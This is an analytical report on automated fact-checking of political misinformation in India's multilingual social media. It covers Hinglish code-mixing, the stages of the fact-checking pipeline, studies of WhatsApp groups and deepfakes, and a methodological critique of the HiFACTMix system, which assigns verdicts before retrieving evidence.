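# Automated fact-checking of political misinformation in India's multilingual social media: deployment and societal risks

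## Languages, platforms and the steps of automated fact-checking

In automated fact-checking, software does some or all of the work of finding statements worth checking, looking for evidence and judging whether the statements are true. Software for Indian politics has to handle many languages, several scripts and a large volume of private messages. Researchers, newsrooms, social media companies and government offices want different things from automated fact-checking.

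Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. If a party worker invents a story about a rival, and a voter believes it and forwards it to relatives, only the party worker is spreading disinformation, even though the two messages may be identical. Software that analyses only the text can at best assess whether it is false. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as from who posted the story first.

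### Languages and platforms

India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages. In *BhashaSutra*, a survey of language technology for India, Kumar, Raj and Saha (2026) report that the country also has hundreds of dialects, and that most work on datasets and tools focuses on a few of the larger languages. Readers use a much wider range of languages. According to Storyboard18's *Surge in Indic language adoption leads to 55% increase in rural internet users* (2025), 98% of India's internet users accessed content in Indian languages.

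Vengattil reported for Reuters in January 2026 that India had nearly 1.02 billion internet users. An industry survey counted about 958 million active users in 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's Internet User Base Crosses 950 Million In 2025* (2026). Figures for individual platforms are less precise because Meta and YouTube's owner, Alphabet, publish none for India. The table compares estimates from the research firm DataReportal, which Vengattil cites, with June 2025 estimates from the measurement firm Comscore, which the trade site Marketing Mind reported. The last column gives the share of respondents who get news on each platform, from Indian Printer and Publisher's coverage of the Digital News Report 2026, an annual survey.

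| Platform | DataReportal (millions) | Comscore (millions) | Use for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 500 | 456 | 58% |
| WhatsApp | – | 430 | 56% |
| Instagram | 481 | 337 | 45% |
| Facebook | 403 | 332 | 39% |
| Telegram | – | 250 | 23% |
| X | 22 | 88 | – |

The two estimates for X differ by a factor of four. For WhatsApp, Yeni Şafak (2026) gives a figure of over 500 million, which is higher than Comscore's and makes India the app's largest market. The news column needs even more caution because Reuters Institute's *India*, the survey's country page, warns that respondents were mainly English-speaking users of online news and do not represent the nation.

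Unlike the other platforms, WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so neither the company nor researchers can read what circulates in a group unless a member shares it with them.

### One claim in Hinglish

The invented message *CM ne sabhi sarkari schools mein free lunch band kar diya hai* means "The chief minister has stopped free lunch in all government schools." It is an example of code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one sentence or conversation. The mixture of Hindi and English is called Hinglish. The message also involves transliteration, since its Hindi words appear in Roman letters instead of Devanagari, the usual script for printed Hindi.

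Four of the twelve words are English (*CM*, *schools*, *free*, *lunch*), but the grammar is Hindi. The particle *ne* follows *CM* and marks the chief minister as the one who acted. *Mein*, "in", comes after *schools*, where English would put it before. The verb, *band kar diya hai*, "has stopped", comes at the end. *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) contrasts this mix of Hindi and English with mixed Spanish and English, whose grammars are fairly similar. Methods designed for such similar pairs do poorly on Hinglish.

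Spelling adds a second difficulty. Devanagari spelling is largely settled, but people write Hindi in Roman letters more or less by ear, and they shorten as they type. Other senders might put the same claim like this:

- *cm ne sbhi sarkari school me free lunch bandh kr dia h*
- *C.M. ne saare govt schools mai muft khana band kar diya*

The second version also swaps words: *saare* for *sabhi* ("all"), *muft khana* for *free lunch*.

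Several of these spellings are also those of other words. *Mein* can be written as *me*, *main* or *may*, which are all English words, and *main* is also a common spelling of the Hindi word for "I". *Band* means "closed" or "stopped" here, but in English it can mean a group of musicians. *Bandh* can mean an embankment or a general strike. A language identifier (a program that labels text by language) may therefore tag *me* and *band* as English. One that has learned Hindi only from Devanagari may not recognise the message as Hindi at all. A translation program that reads *band* as English could produce "The chief minister has made a free lunch band in all government schools", which loses the accusation before any checking starts.

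Real examples look similar. Srivastava and Singh reproduce a false message that the World Health Organization had declared India free of "Karuna" and that UNESCO was giving "PM narinder Modi" an award for best prime minister. *Karuna* here means Corona, but it is also the ordinary Hindi word for compassion. In 2021, Srivastava and Singh found no research on fake news in code-mixed text.

### From message to explanation

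*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the usual automated sequence as claim detection, claim matching, evidence retrieval, a verdict and an explanation. It divides the routine of professional fact-checkers into nine stages and finds that the software covers only some of them.

Claim detection finds the statements in a stream of posts or messages that can be checked and are worth checking. If the lunch message also includes a festival greeting, the remark *yeh CM bilkul bekaar hai* ("this chief minister is completely useless") and a plea to forward everything to ten groups, the system should select only the sentence about lunch. Systems usually identify claims first and then rank them by how much they merit a check.

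Even then, the claim is still too vague to check. India has about thirty chief ministers, and the message gives neither the state nor the date. *Band* could mean the end of the scheme or a closure over the summer holidays. A human fact-checker settles these details before looking for evidence. Kekatos and colleagues found that automated systems largely lack this step. Some resolve references such as "he" or "there" but do not identify the period, place or quantity in question.

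Claim matching compares a new claim with a store of earlier ones and returns any that mean the same thing, along with their fact-checks if they exist. A common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the program computes *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the result is above some threshold, the program treats the claims as a match. When this works well, all three spellings of the lunch claim lead to a single fact-check, and a newsroom doesn't have to do the work three times. But replacing *band* with *shuru* ("started") reverses the claim's meaning while leaving eleven of its twelve words unchanged, so the embeddings may stay close. Kekatos and colleagues point out that although matching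 is a routine task, nobody has stated when two claims count as equivalent.

If no match turns up, evidence retrieval searches a collection of documents, which may be the open web, for the few most relevant to the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) notes that the informal language of social media widens the gap in vocabulary between claim and evidence. For the lunch claim, a search for the words *free lunch band* would miss documents that use the official name of India's school meal scheme, PM POSHAN. It would also miss a state's order about the scheme, which may be in Marathi or Tamil.

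The verdict step takes the claim and the retrieved documents and assigns a label. Research systems often use three: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. If the search finds a circular that suspends meals for a week in one district and confirms that they continue everywhere else, "refutes" is right because the claim was about *all* government schools, though a newsroom might well print "partly true" or "misleading". Fact-checking organisations each use their own scale, and there is no agreed way to convert between them, so it is hard to compare a model's labels with theirs. If the search finds nothing, the right label is "not enough information", because a system that chose "refutes" would reject true claims that no newspaper has reported yet.

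The explanation step takes the claim, the evidence and the verdict, and produces text for a reader. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) recounts how work on this step has moved from short justifications to whole fact-checking articles. Fluent text is easy to produce, but research reviewed in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) finds that fact-checkers need explanations they can inspect and trace back to the evidence. Kekatos and colleagues warn that an explanation can sound reasonable without following from the documents it cites. The reader then cannot tell a confident mistake from a correct answer. Newsrooms also correct a published verdict when the facts change, as they would if the state really did end school meals a month later. Automated systems mostly lack this stage as well.

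### Measuring how well a system does

Precision is the share of items a system flags as false that really are false. Recall is the share of all false items that the system flags. Accuracy is the share of all items that get the right label. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*), and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all verdict classes, counting each class equally.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of measure matters. Of 1,000 messages, 50 are false, so the base rate (the share of examined items that are false) is 5%. A system flags 80 messages, 40 of which are false, giving it a precision of 50%, a recall of 80% and an accuracy of 95%. A program that calls every message true is also 95% accurate, though it catches no false messages. Macro-F1 is about 0.79 for the first system and 0.49 for the second. Half of the first system's flags are still wrong, and that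 proportion would rise with a lower base rate. Any score for an Indian system therefore depends on how much of the material is false, which is hard to find out in private groups.

### Four expected uses

Whether 50% precision is tolerable depends on who receives the flags and what they do with them, which researchers often don't specify. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined 100 highly cited papers, mainly their introductions, and recorded who should use each system, how, and to what end. It judged 56% of the papers vague. The most common kind of vagueness, in 31%, was to promise that software would identify misinformation without saying what should happen next. The paper is older, and its sample favours work that had already had time to gather citations, but the criticism still applies to any system whose developers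 report a score without naming a user.

One use, proposed in 18% of the papers, is to help professional fact-checkers. Here a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a journalist's time. Several papers proposed giving fact-checkers a truth score for each claim, but fact-checkers have expressed strong doubts that such scores are useful. They would rather have help with monitoring the media, detecting claims and finding evidence.

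A second use is to answer users directly, as a chatbot does when someone pastes in a forwarded message and asks whether it is true. Tools for readers were a goal in only 8% of the papers, but 22% proposed automating fact-checking from end to end, with no journalist to catch mistakes. Among papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and just 31% included any retrieval of evidence. Full automation has since become a less common aim in published research. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) found it in 7.8% of 102 papers from 2023 and 2024, and assistance to fact-checkers in 27.5%. The study sorted the papers with software whose labels overlapped with human ones by only about 35% in a test, so the decline is more believable than its size. In the 2026 survey, 22% of Indian respondents used chatbots for news, compared with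 10% across all countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *Alarm bells are ringing in my brain*.

Platforms can also use the output to label posts or show them to fewer people. A true post wrongly classed as false then loses readers, and its author may never learn why. Automated moderation appeared in 4% of the papers that Schlichtkrull and colleagues read, and half of those papers suggested deleting whatever the software classed as false. The researchers doubt that deletion works, since it can push a message onto other platforms or draw attention to it.

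The fourth use is to support official rebuttals, in which a government body declares a claim about government business false. This research barely covers it. The nearest category in either study is lie detection for police and courts, which accounts for 1% of the papers in the earlier study. Supporting official rebuttals changes the checker's position more than any other use, because the state has a stake in the answer. If a state government ran the system on the lunch claim, the chief minister's administration would choose the evidence, issue the verdict and benefit from a finding of "false".

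## What circulates in India's political WhatsApp groups

The number of false alarms a system raises depends heavily on the base rate of misinformation, which researchers cannot measure directly on an encrypted service. Instead, they join groups that are open to anyone or ask members of private groups to share messages. Some also study tiplines, accounts to which people forward suspicious messages, as in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025). However, tiplines receive only the messages people choose to forward.

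### Public groups before the 2019 election

Indian parties use public WhatsApp groups, which anyone with the invitation link can join, to reach new audiences. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for links connected with parties, religious groups and their leaders. They discarded the non-political links and joined more than 5,000 groups. Between October 2018 and June 2019 they collected over 5 million messages from more than 250,000 users. About half of the content was in Hindi, followed by English, Telugu and other regional languages. The study covers only the 1.6 million images.

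Three journalists with fact-checking experience reviewed 2,500 images, the 2,000 most shared and 500 chosen at random. They could read the surrounding chat and run a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture on the web. They marked each image as obvious misinformation, already fact-checked as false, obviously not misinformation, or in need of a proper fact-check. Popular images were heavily overrepresented in this sample, so Garimella and Eckles weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. They estimate that about 13% of all image shares were misinformation, including roughly 3% that fact-checkers had already debunked.

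The true figure is probably higher, because about 42% of shares fell into the "needs a proper fact-check" category. If a quarter of those were false, the total would be nearly 24%. The journalists mostly agreed when they chose one of the two clear labels, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the score was only 0.42 when the uncertain label was included.

The choice of groups is a bigger problem. About 24% of them belonged to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs nationally, or to religious groups loosely supporting it, and only 5% to the main opposition party, Congress. WhatsApp has no directory of groups, so Garimella and Eckles could not tell whether Congress ran fewer of them or its groups were just harder to find. They report more misinformation among images in BJP groups (8%) than in Congress groups (3%), but this is weak evidence about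 the parties because the sample has so few Congress groups. The imbalance also means that a detector trained on these images learns from partisan falsehoods that come mostly from the BJP side.

### Donated messages

Public political groups are also a poor guide to what people receive from relatives, neighbours and colleagues. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes a tool that collects messages from private groups through "data donation". A fieldworker visits someone at home or in the village and explains the study. The participant, who is paid, scans a code that links their WhatsApp account to the researchers' server, much like linking it to a computer. The server then downloads messages from the groups the participant has agreed to share, without the fieldworker seeing them. Before storage, software removes names, phone numbers and email addresses. It also blurs faces,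 except in pictures that appear in several groups and so are unlikely to be private.

The method leaves out one-to-one chats and small groups. Participants can also withhold any group they don't want a researcher to see, and those may well include the most extreme ones. The other members of a group haven't consented, so the anonymisation has to be thorough.

Three studies have used the tool in northern and eastern India. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) covers one village in Jharkhand state, where all the donors were Hindu men aged 21 to 34. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) uses a much larger sample from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The survey team picked ten districts at random and ten villages in each, then recruited people until the sample matched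 the census for age, caste and religion, but not gender. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella, 2026) covers 100 places in the same state, including towns, around the 2024 national election.

| Study | Period | Donors | Groups | Messages coded by people | Misinformation among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and colleagues | June–August 2023 | 31 | 164 | 604, all viral | 26% |
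| Liu and colleagues | October 2023–June 2024 | 3,500 | 5,953 | 2,019, all viral | 20% |
| Nemani and Garimella | April–September 2024 | 3,127 | 4,818 | 16,379, viral and not | – |

"Viral" messages here are those WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", a label it adds after a chain of at least five forwards. About 1% of messages in the 2024 sample had this label. The 20% and 26% are therefore shares of a small and unusual part of the traffic, and each figure rests on the judgement of a single fact-checker. Nemani and Garimella used their coded messages to test software, not to estimate how common misinformation was.

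An automated system's flags can be much more accurate when it checks only viral messages than when it checks all messages. Suppose viral messages are 1% of the total, a fifth of them are false, and all other messages are true. Two messages in every thousand are then false. The hypothetical system in the previous section caught 80% of false messages and wrongly flagged about 4% of true ones. If it ran on all messages, fewer than 4 in 100 of its flags would be right, compared with about 83 in 100 if it ran only on viral messages.

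In the Jharkhand village, 44% of the false messages were anti-Muslim. Groups organised around caste or Hindu nationalism made up 13% of the groups but supplied 40% of the viral messages. Fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 false messages, so even perfect claim matching could have caught only 38% of them. Garimella and colleagues found no fact-check in any of the groups, as a link, text, image or video, and only one case of a member correcting a false message. They suspect that fact-checks don't reach these groups, rather than that people read and ignore them, but a sample of 31 young men in one village is too small to confirm this.

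Liu and colleagues also examined whether false messages travel further. They could see when a message first appeared in each donated group, but not where it had come from. They inferred the likely routes from the timing, then estimated the full spread by assuming their sample held about 2% of the relevant groups. On average, a false message spread from one group to 3.68 others, and the chain ran for 4.86 steps. For ordinary viral messages the figures were 3.47 and 4.77. These small differences compound with each step. Raising the first number to the power of the second gives roughly 560 groups in the outermost layer for a false message and 380 for an ordinary one. In simulations the method overestimated the depth of short-lived chains by 17% to 25%, so the finding that false messages spread further is more reliable than the exact figures.

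### Old pictures and new captions

About 65% of the political content that Nemani and Garimella analysed was images or video. Among political messages, 10.3% of videos were viral, compared with 1.1% of texts. A program that processes only text would miss most of this content and an even larger share of the viral messages.

Old images with a false new context were the largest category of visual misinformation in the 2019 groups, at 34%. Memes with invented quotations or statistics came next at 30%, and doctored photographs made up about 10%. In one case, people shared an old photograph of a burial as proof that an Indian airstrike had killed terrorists in Pakistan. The falsehood came from pairing an unaltered photograph with a caption that reads like any other news item. A text-only tool receives only the caption, and not even that if the caption is part of the picture or arrives as a separate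 message.

Software can help by recognising the picture. A perceptual hash reduces an image to a short code (256 bits in the version Garimella and Eckles used), and copies with a new border, a crop or a few added words get nearly the same code. Garimella and Eckles propose a shared store of old and fact-checked images that anyone could check a new image against. But a match would prove only that the picture is older than the event. Newspapers print archive photographs too, so someone still has to read the caption and decide what it claims.

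Attempts to skip that step went badly. One image classifier separated misinformation from random images with over 95% accuracy, but its accuracy could fall to 55% on images from a different period, where guessing would give 50%. A tool for spotting manipulated pixels flagged a harmless greeting card because someone had added text to it. When Nemani and Garimella had newer models label messages as misleading or not, the F1 score was 0.26, or 0.54 after correcting for the rarity of misleading messages. For the much simpler task of identifying political messages, the scores were 0.67 and 0.77. Stronger models have appeared since those tests in 2025. However, local people in the study often disagreed about the labels themselves, and better models won't remove that difficulty.

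Pictures also spread easily between languages, since the sender has to translate only the caption. *Fake News in India*, an overview in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, cites research on this from ShareChat, an Indian social network, covering 14 languages during the 2019 election. ShareChat users can forward posts directly to WhatsApp. *Check Mate* (2020) reproduces a typical post, an image with a rhyming Hindi slogan saying that everyone in the BJP is a "worker" while everyone in Congress is "labour" for one family. Both nouns are English words in Devanagari letters, the reverse of the Hinglish lunch message, which has Hindi words in Roman letters. A checking system has to extract the text from the picture before it can deal with this mix of languages and scripts.

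Television is another source of material. Nemani and Garimella used software to describe every image and video in words, then compared the embeddings of those descriptions with headlines from the YouTube channels of five prime-time news presenters. They found 2,884 WhatsApp messages that matched the television stories, and 62% of these messages were clips, screenshots or other images.

### What fact-check archives can show

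Archives of published fact-checks cover more languages and years than any of the WhatsApp samples. Singhal, Shah and Kumaraguru built one of the largest, FactDrill, from 11 Indian websites certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. It contains 22,435 stories in 13 languages, published between 2013 and 2020. The original paper, *Factorization of Fact-Checks for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2021), lists Bangla, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Assamese among them, but also Sinhala and Burmese, which are spoken mainly in Sri Lanka and Myanmar. Each record includes the text and details such as the attached media, the event concerned and the reaction on social media. It also includes an explanation of how the fact-checker reached the verdict, which the researchers had to extract by hand.

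Regional languages first appear in the collection in 2018, when the number of stories also rises, and politics is the most common subject. *Fake News in India* interprets these patterns as showing how false news itself developed, but the data cannot support that because the collection includes only stories that newsrooms chose to check. If a website hired its first Telugu fact-checkers in 2018, Telugu falsehoods would first appear in the collection that year, however long they had been circulating. Politics may dominate because most false stories are political, or because editors prioritize political stories.

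Such an archive is also very useful for claim matching, and researchers can use it to learn what kinds of falsehood exist. But they can't use it to estimate what share of messages is false, because fact-checkers rarely write up the true and dull messages that fill most groups, so nearly everything in the archive is false. Kumar and colleagues list several later collections, and any that draws on published fact-checks has the same limitation.

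### The share made with AI

The same distinction explains why estimates of AI-made misinformation differ widely. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined just over 2,000 viral items from August to October 2023, donated by about 400 people in rural India. Fewer than a dozen (less than 0.6%) were recognisably made with AI. They included images of a futuristic railway station, passed off as the new one in the temple city of Ayodhya, and a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Garimella found no AI-written text but notes that it is hard to recognise, so the count effectively covers only images and video. During the 2024 national election, the news site Context still described AI deepfakes as rare on Indian social media and simpler forms of misleading video as more common.

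Those figures are now dated. In *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, Chowdhury (2026) counted 219 items of AI-generated content among the 1,067 fact-checks that BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published in 2025. That is 20.5%, up from 8.35% in 2024. The number of AI items also doubled, from 108, so the share did not rise merely because BOOM published fewer fact-checks. But these are shares of fact-checks, so comparing the 20.5% with the 0.6% would not show how much AI content on WhatsApp has grown.

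Not all of the AI content was political. Some 78 of the 219 items were what BOOM calls "AI slop", such as fake pictures of Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival. Another 45 were deepfakes of generals, politicians and news presenters, many of them from the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025. The donated WhatsApp samples end in September 2024, so they cannot show whether AI content's share of viral messages has also risen.

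### Party networks and the 2018 lynchings

Garimella argues that AI changes less than one might think because the hard part was always getting content to millions of people, rather than making it, and parties could already do that. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) reports that parties have created thousands of public WhatsApp groups, and cites a 2018 survey in which more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to one. The BJP has run "IT cells", teams that produce and circulate political content, for over a decade. It has also used WhatsApp groups to coordinate posts on Twitter and get its topics trending there.

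Both the BJP and Congress have faced accusations of spreading false information on WhatsApp, and the fact-checking site Alt News includes a video shared by another party, the Aam Aadmi Party, in its review of political misinformation in 2025. The political scientist Gilles Verniers told the Reuters Institute, for *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, that misinformation and disinformation have long been a key part of political strategy in India.

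It is less clear how much of what people receive comes from these organisations. Pro-government stories accounted for 59% of the WhatsApp messages that Nemani and Garimella matched to television. On average, 41% of the messages about a pro-government story were viral, compared with 20% for a neutral story. Nemani and Garimella suggest that the ruling party's media strategy and its private distribution are coordinated. But they started from a set of programmes in which pro-government stories were already prominent, and supporters forward what they like without anyone's instructions. Only about 10% of the groups in the sample were explicitly political. Researchers would have to trace messages to the first sender to tell a campaign from ordinary enthusiasm, which the data do not allow.

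Some of the worst harm came from rumours with no obvious electoral purpose. In 2018, false stories about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, and mobs killed more than two dozen innocent people, according to research cited by Liu and colleagues. Garimella and Chauchard caution that scholars still have much to do to establish WhatsApp's role in such events. A fact-check published the next morning is too late to counter such a rumour.

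WhatsApp now lets users forward a message to at most five groups, or to only one if it has already been forwarded several times. The limit slows every viral message, true or false, but it has the advantage that nobody needs to read messages to enforce it.

### The elections of 2026 and 2027

False claims now circulate regularly around state elections. BOOM published 77 fact-checks about the 2025 election in Bihar, of which 16 concerned allegations of stolen votes and nine concerned deepfakes of political leaders. Much of the misinformation still used older methods that don't require AI. For example, The Quint checked a Facebook post that falsely claimed Bihar had recorded 74.5 million votes from 74.2 million voters. Before the 2026 elections in Assam, West Bengal, Tamil Nadu, Kerala and Puducherry, Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reported that deepfakes were already circulating, but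 gave no figure for how many voters saw them.

Seven more states vote in 2027, including Uttar Pradesh, where most of the donated messages came from. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls* (Nanjappa, October 2026) quotes unnamed intelligence officials who expect hostile groups to increase their output of deepfake videos of politicians from five or ten a day to at least 100 or 150. The officials believe the aim is to overwhelm fact-checkers. They expect the videos to reach rural voters directly through WhatsApp forwards, along with mass voice messages that imitate politicians. In November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that Pakistani accounts were posing as Indian parties to stir up conflict before the Uttar Pradesh election.

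The officials gave no evidence for their numbers, and a security agency has reasons to stress a foreign threat. But BOOM did only 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, about three a day on all subjects. If the forecast is even roughly right, fact-checkers will have to leave most of the videos unchecked, and they could be accused of bias in choosing which ones to check.

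## HiFACTMix, a system for checking politicians' claims in Hinglish

Fact-checkers could cover more of what circulates if software did part of their work, but the software would have to handle Hinglish. *HiFACTMix* (Thakur, Sharma and Chopra, 2025) presents a system meant to do most of that work, taking a politician's claim and producing a verdict and a written explanation. The researchers, from Amity University in Noida, near Delhi, report 84.3% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret, mainly because the system appears to reach its verdict before it looks for evidence.

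### Where the claims came from

The HiFACT dataset contains 1,500 claims by the chief ministers of India's 28 states, which Thakur and colleagues collected from speeches, interviews and social media posts. Each record has the claim in Hinglish, a passage of evidence that annotators found by hand, and a verdict. Some also have a written explanation. The claims average 14.2 tokens (words or parts of words), and 55% of the tokens are English. The evidence passages average 34.8 tokens, 48% of them English.

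Thakur and colleagues do not explain how they obtained Hinglish claims from states where leaders seldom speak Hindi. The chief ministers of Tamil Nadu, Kerala and Mizoram address voters mostly in Tamil, Malayalam and Mizo, and resistance to Hindi has been a political cause in Tamil Nadu for decades. Some of these leaders may mix Hindi and English on national television, but someone probably translated the claims of the others. The sources listed in the paper's ethics statement add to the doubt, because government portals, official press releases and news sites rarely publish in Hinglish. Even when a speech is in Hinglish, someone must transcribe it, and a careful transcriber will spell more consistently than people do on WhatsApp.

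Other researchers also make Hinglish artificially, but they describe how. For *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), researchers could not get natural Hinglish questions and answers, so they used a dictionary to replace some nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi sentences with English ones. For *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026), GPT-5.3 Instant generated code-mixed questions in 11 Indian languages and native speakers checked them.

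The method matters because it could let a classifier tell true claims from false ones without any knowledge of the facts. If, for example, the team took its false claims from fact-checking articles and its true ones from press releases, then translated both, the two groups would differ in style. The evidence could also reveal the verdict. A mixture of English reports and Hindi documents could average 48% English, but if the individual passages are code-mixed, the annotators probably wrote them, and a passage written by someone who already knows the verdict can easily reveal it.

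Anyone with the data could settle these questions quickly. Thakur and colleagues promise to release all outputs under open licences, but the paper's public record lists only one version, dated 4 August 2025, with no link to data or code. As of December 2026, there appears to be no later version, public copy of HiFACT or published reply.

### How the system works

A user types a claim into a web page, such as the message about free school lunches. The system splits the claim into tokens and passes them to MuRIL, a Google language model, which turns the claim into an embedding of 768 numbers.

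MuRIL is a sensible choice for this step. Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021) trained it on 16 Indian languages and English, using pairs of texts with the same content in an Indian script and in Roman letters. When they tested it on finding names of people, places and organisations in transliterated text, it scored an average F1 of 57.7 out of 100, against 14.2 for mBERT, an older general-purpose multilingual model. However, most of the Roman-letter training text was Wikipedia text transliterated by software, so its spelling is more regular than that of people who spell words as they sound.

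A small neural network then assigns the verdict. If *x* is the claim's embedding, a typical network of this kind computes

*h* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *z* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂,

where training sets the values of *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The vector *z* has one number for each of the four labels, and the probability of label *k* is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all four. The label with the highest probability becomes the verdict.

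The system then retrieves evidence. MuRIL has already turned every stored evidence statement into an embedding. FAISS, a search library from Facebook, finds the statement whose embedding *v* is closest to the claim's embedding *x*, using the straight-line distance √Σ(*x*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)². This is standard vector search, which many search engines and chatbots use. Thakur and colleagues call it "quantum-inspired" and put "Quantum" in the name of the full pipeline, though nothing they describe comes from quantum computing.

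The paper gives even less support for the term "graph-aware" in its title. The abstract mentions an evidence graph and "graph neural reasoning", but the methods section never defines the graph's nodes or what connects them. Since the search returns only one statement, there would be little to connect.

Thakur and colleagues do not report how often the search finds the right statement. MuRIL's embeddings are weak at this without further training. Khanuja and colleagues used them to match sentences with their English translations, and found the right translation for 31.5% of Hindi sentences in Devanagari but only 14.9% of those in Roman letters. Training on HiFACT might improve the embeddings. But training to predict verdicts could also give claims with the same label similar embeddings, whatever their subject, which would make the search worse.

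A nearest-neighbour search also returns the closest statement in the store even when none is relevant. If the store has no statement about the school lunch order, the system might return one about school meals in another state. Thakur and colleagues mention no cut-off beyond which it reports no match.

Finally, FLAN-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, uses the claim and the retrieved statement to write an explanation. The web page then shows the user the verdict, the evidence, the explanation and a score for the explanation's quality.

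### The reported scores

Thakur and colleagues trained the system on 70% of the claims, used 10% to adjust its settings and tested it on the remaining 20%. They compared it with four other models. The best of these four was CM-BERT, which was trained on Hinglish and other code-mixed text.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HiFACTMix | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| CM-BERT | 75.2% | 71.3% |

The test set is small, at 300 claims (a fifth of 1,500). With accuracy *p* on *n* claims, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For HiFACTMix, with *p* = 0.843, the margin is 4.1 points, so its true accuracy on claims of this kind could plausibly be between 80% and 88%. For CM-BERT, the margin is 4.9 points. If the two errors were independent, the 9.1-point gap would have a margin of about 6.4 points, so HiFACTMix is probably better on such claims, by about 3 to 15 points. Comparing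 the systems claim by claim would give a tighter estimate, but Thakur and colleagues have not published the results needed to do so.

CM-BERT's 75.2% is also slightly odd, because it would mean 225.6 correct answers out of 300. It must be an average over several runs or come from a test set of a different size, but the paper mentions neither.

Besides sampling error, the labels themselves can be wrong. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova and colleagues relabelled a sample of model errors on other datasets. Their two annotators agreed only moderately (0.55, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers treated differences of less than about 5 points as noise. Thakur and colleagues give no figure for agreement, but they mention that some of the model's errors were on claims where the human annotators had disagreed.

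The data split probably makes the test easier too. The HiFACTMix paper balances the training and test sets by label, type of claim and language, but does not mention keeping all of a speaker's claims in the same set. If speakers were not separated, the average chief minister would have about 38 claims in training and 11 in the test. Politicians repeat themselves, so some test claims may be near copies of training claims. Testing on states or months that were absent from training would be harder and closer to real use.

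High scores are common in this field. In *SoK: Machine Learning for Misinformation Detection*, Xiao and Mayer (2025) reviewed 248 well-cited papers on English-language misinformation. Of the papers that reported performance, about 70% reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Xiao and Mayer still concluded that fully automated detection has limited effectiveness, because the systems did poorly on material unlike their training data. Only one of the papers on individual claims reported a real-time test.

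The paper is also inconsistent about which labels HiFACTMix was predicting. The sections on the data and the experiments list true, false, partially true and *unverified*, but the methods section has *partially false* in place of *unverified*. With "unverified", the system can flag claims for which it has too little evidence. With "partially false", it has to give a verdict on every claim, and the label overlaps with "partially true" because a claim that is partially true is usually partially false as well. Thakur and colleagues probably tested the version with "unverified", since the results mention it as one of the labels on which HiFACTMix improved most.

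### Verdicts without evidence

According to the methods section, the classifier's only input is the claim's embedding, and the formula above contains *x* but no term for evidence. The system searches for evidence only after making a prediction, to "support" it. On this description, the system would give the same verdict if someone replaced every evidence statement in the store with its opposite.

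The lunch message names neither a state nor a date, so a classifier that receives only its words must give the same answer for every state and every month, even if the claim is true in some and false in others. It also cannot determine whether a claim is "unverified", because that depends on what evidence exists. At most, it can learn what sort of claim tends to lack evidence.

Such a classifier can still score well if the wording of a claim is a clue to its label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found this in FEVER, a popular dataset of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. A model that received only the claims got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. The annotators had often made a false claim by negating a true one, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in claims that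 the evidence refuted.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test that systems could not solve from the wording of the claims alone. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair stating the contrary facts, so that each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence. One leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that it had not learned to rely on the evidence it was given.

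Dataset builders can check for the problem in advance by training a model on the claims alone. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset of the same type, reports an accuracy of 0.58 for such a model, barely above the 0.56 from always choosing the most common label. Thakur and colleagues report no such check.

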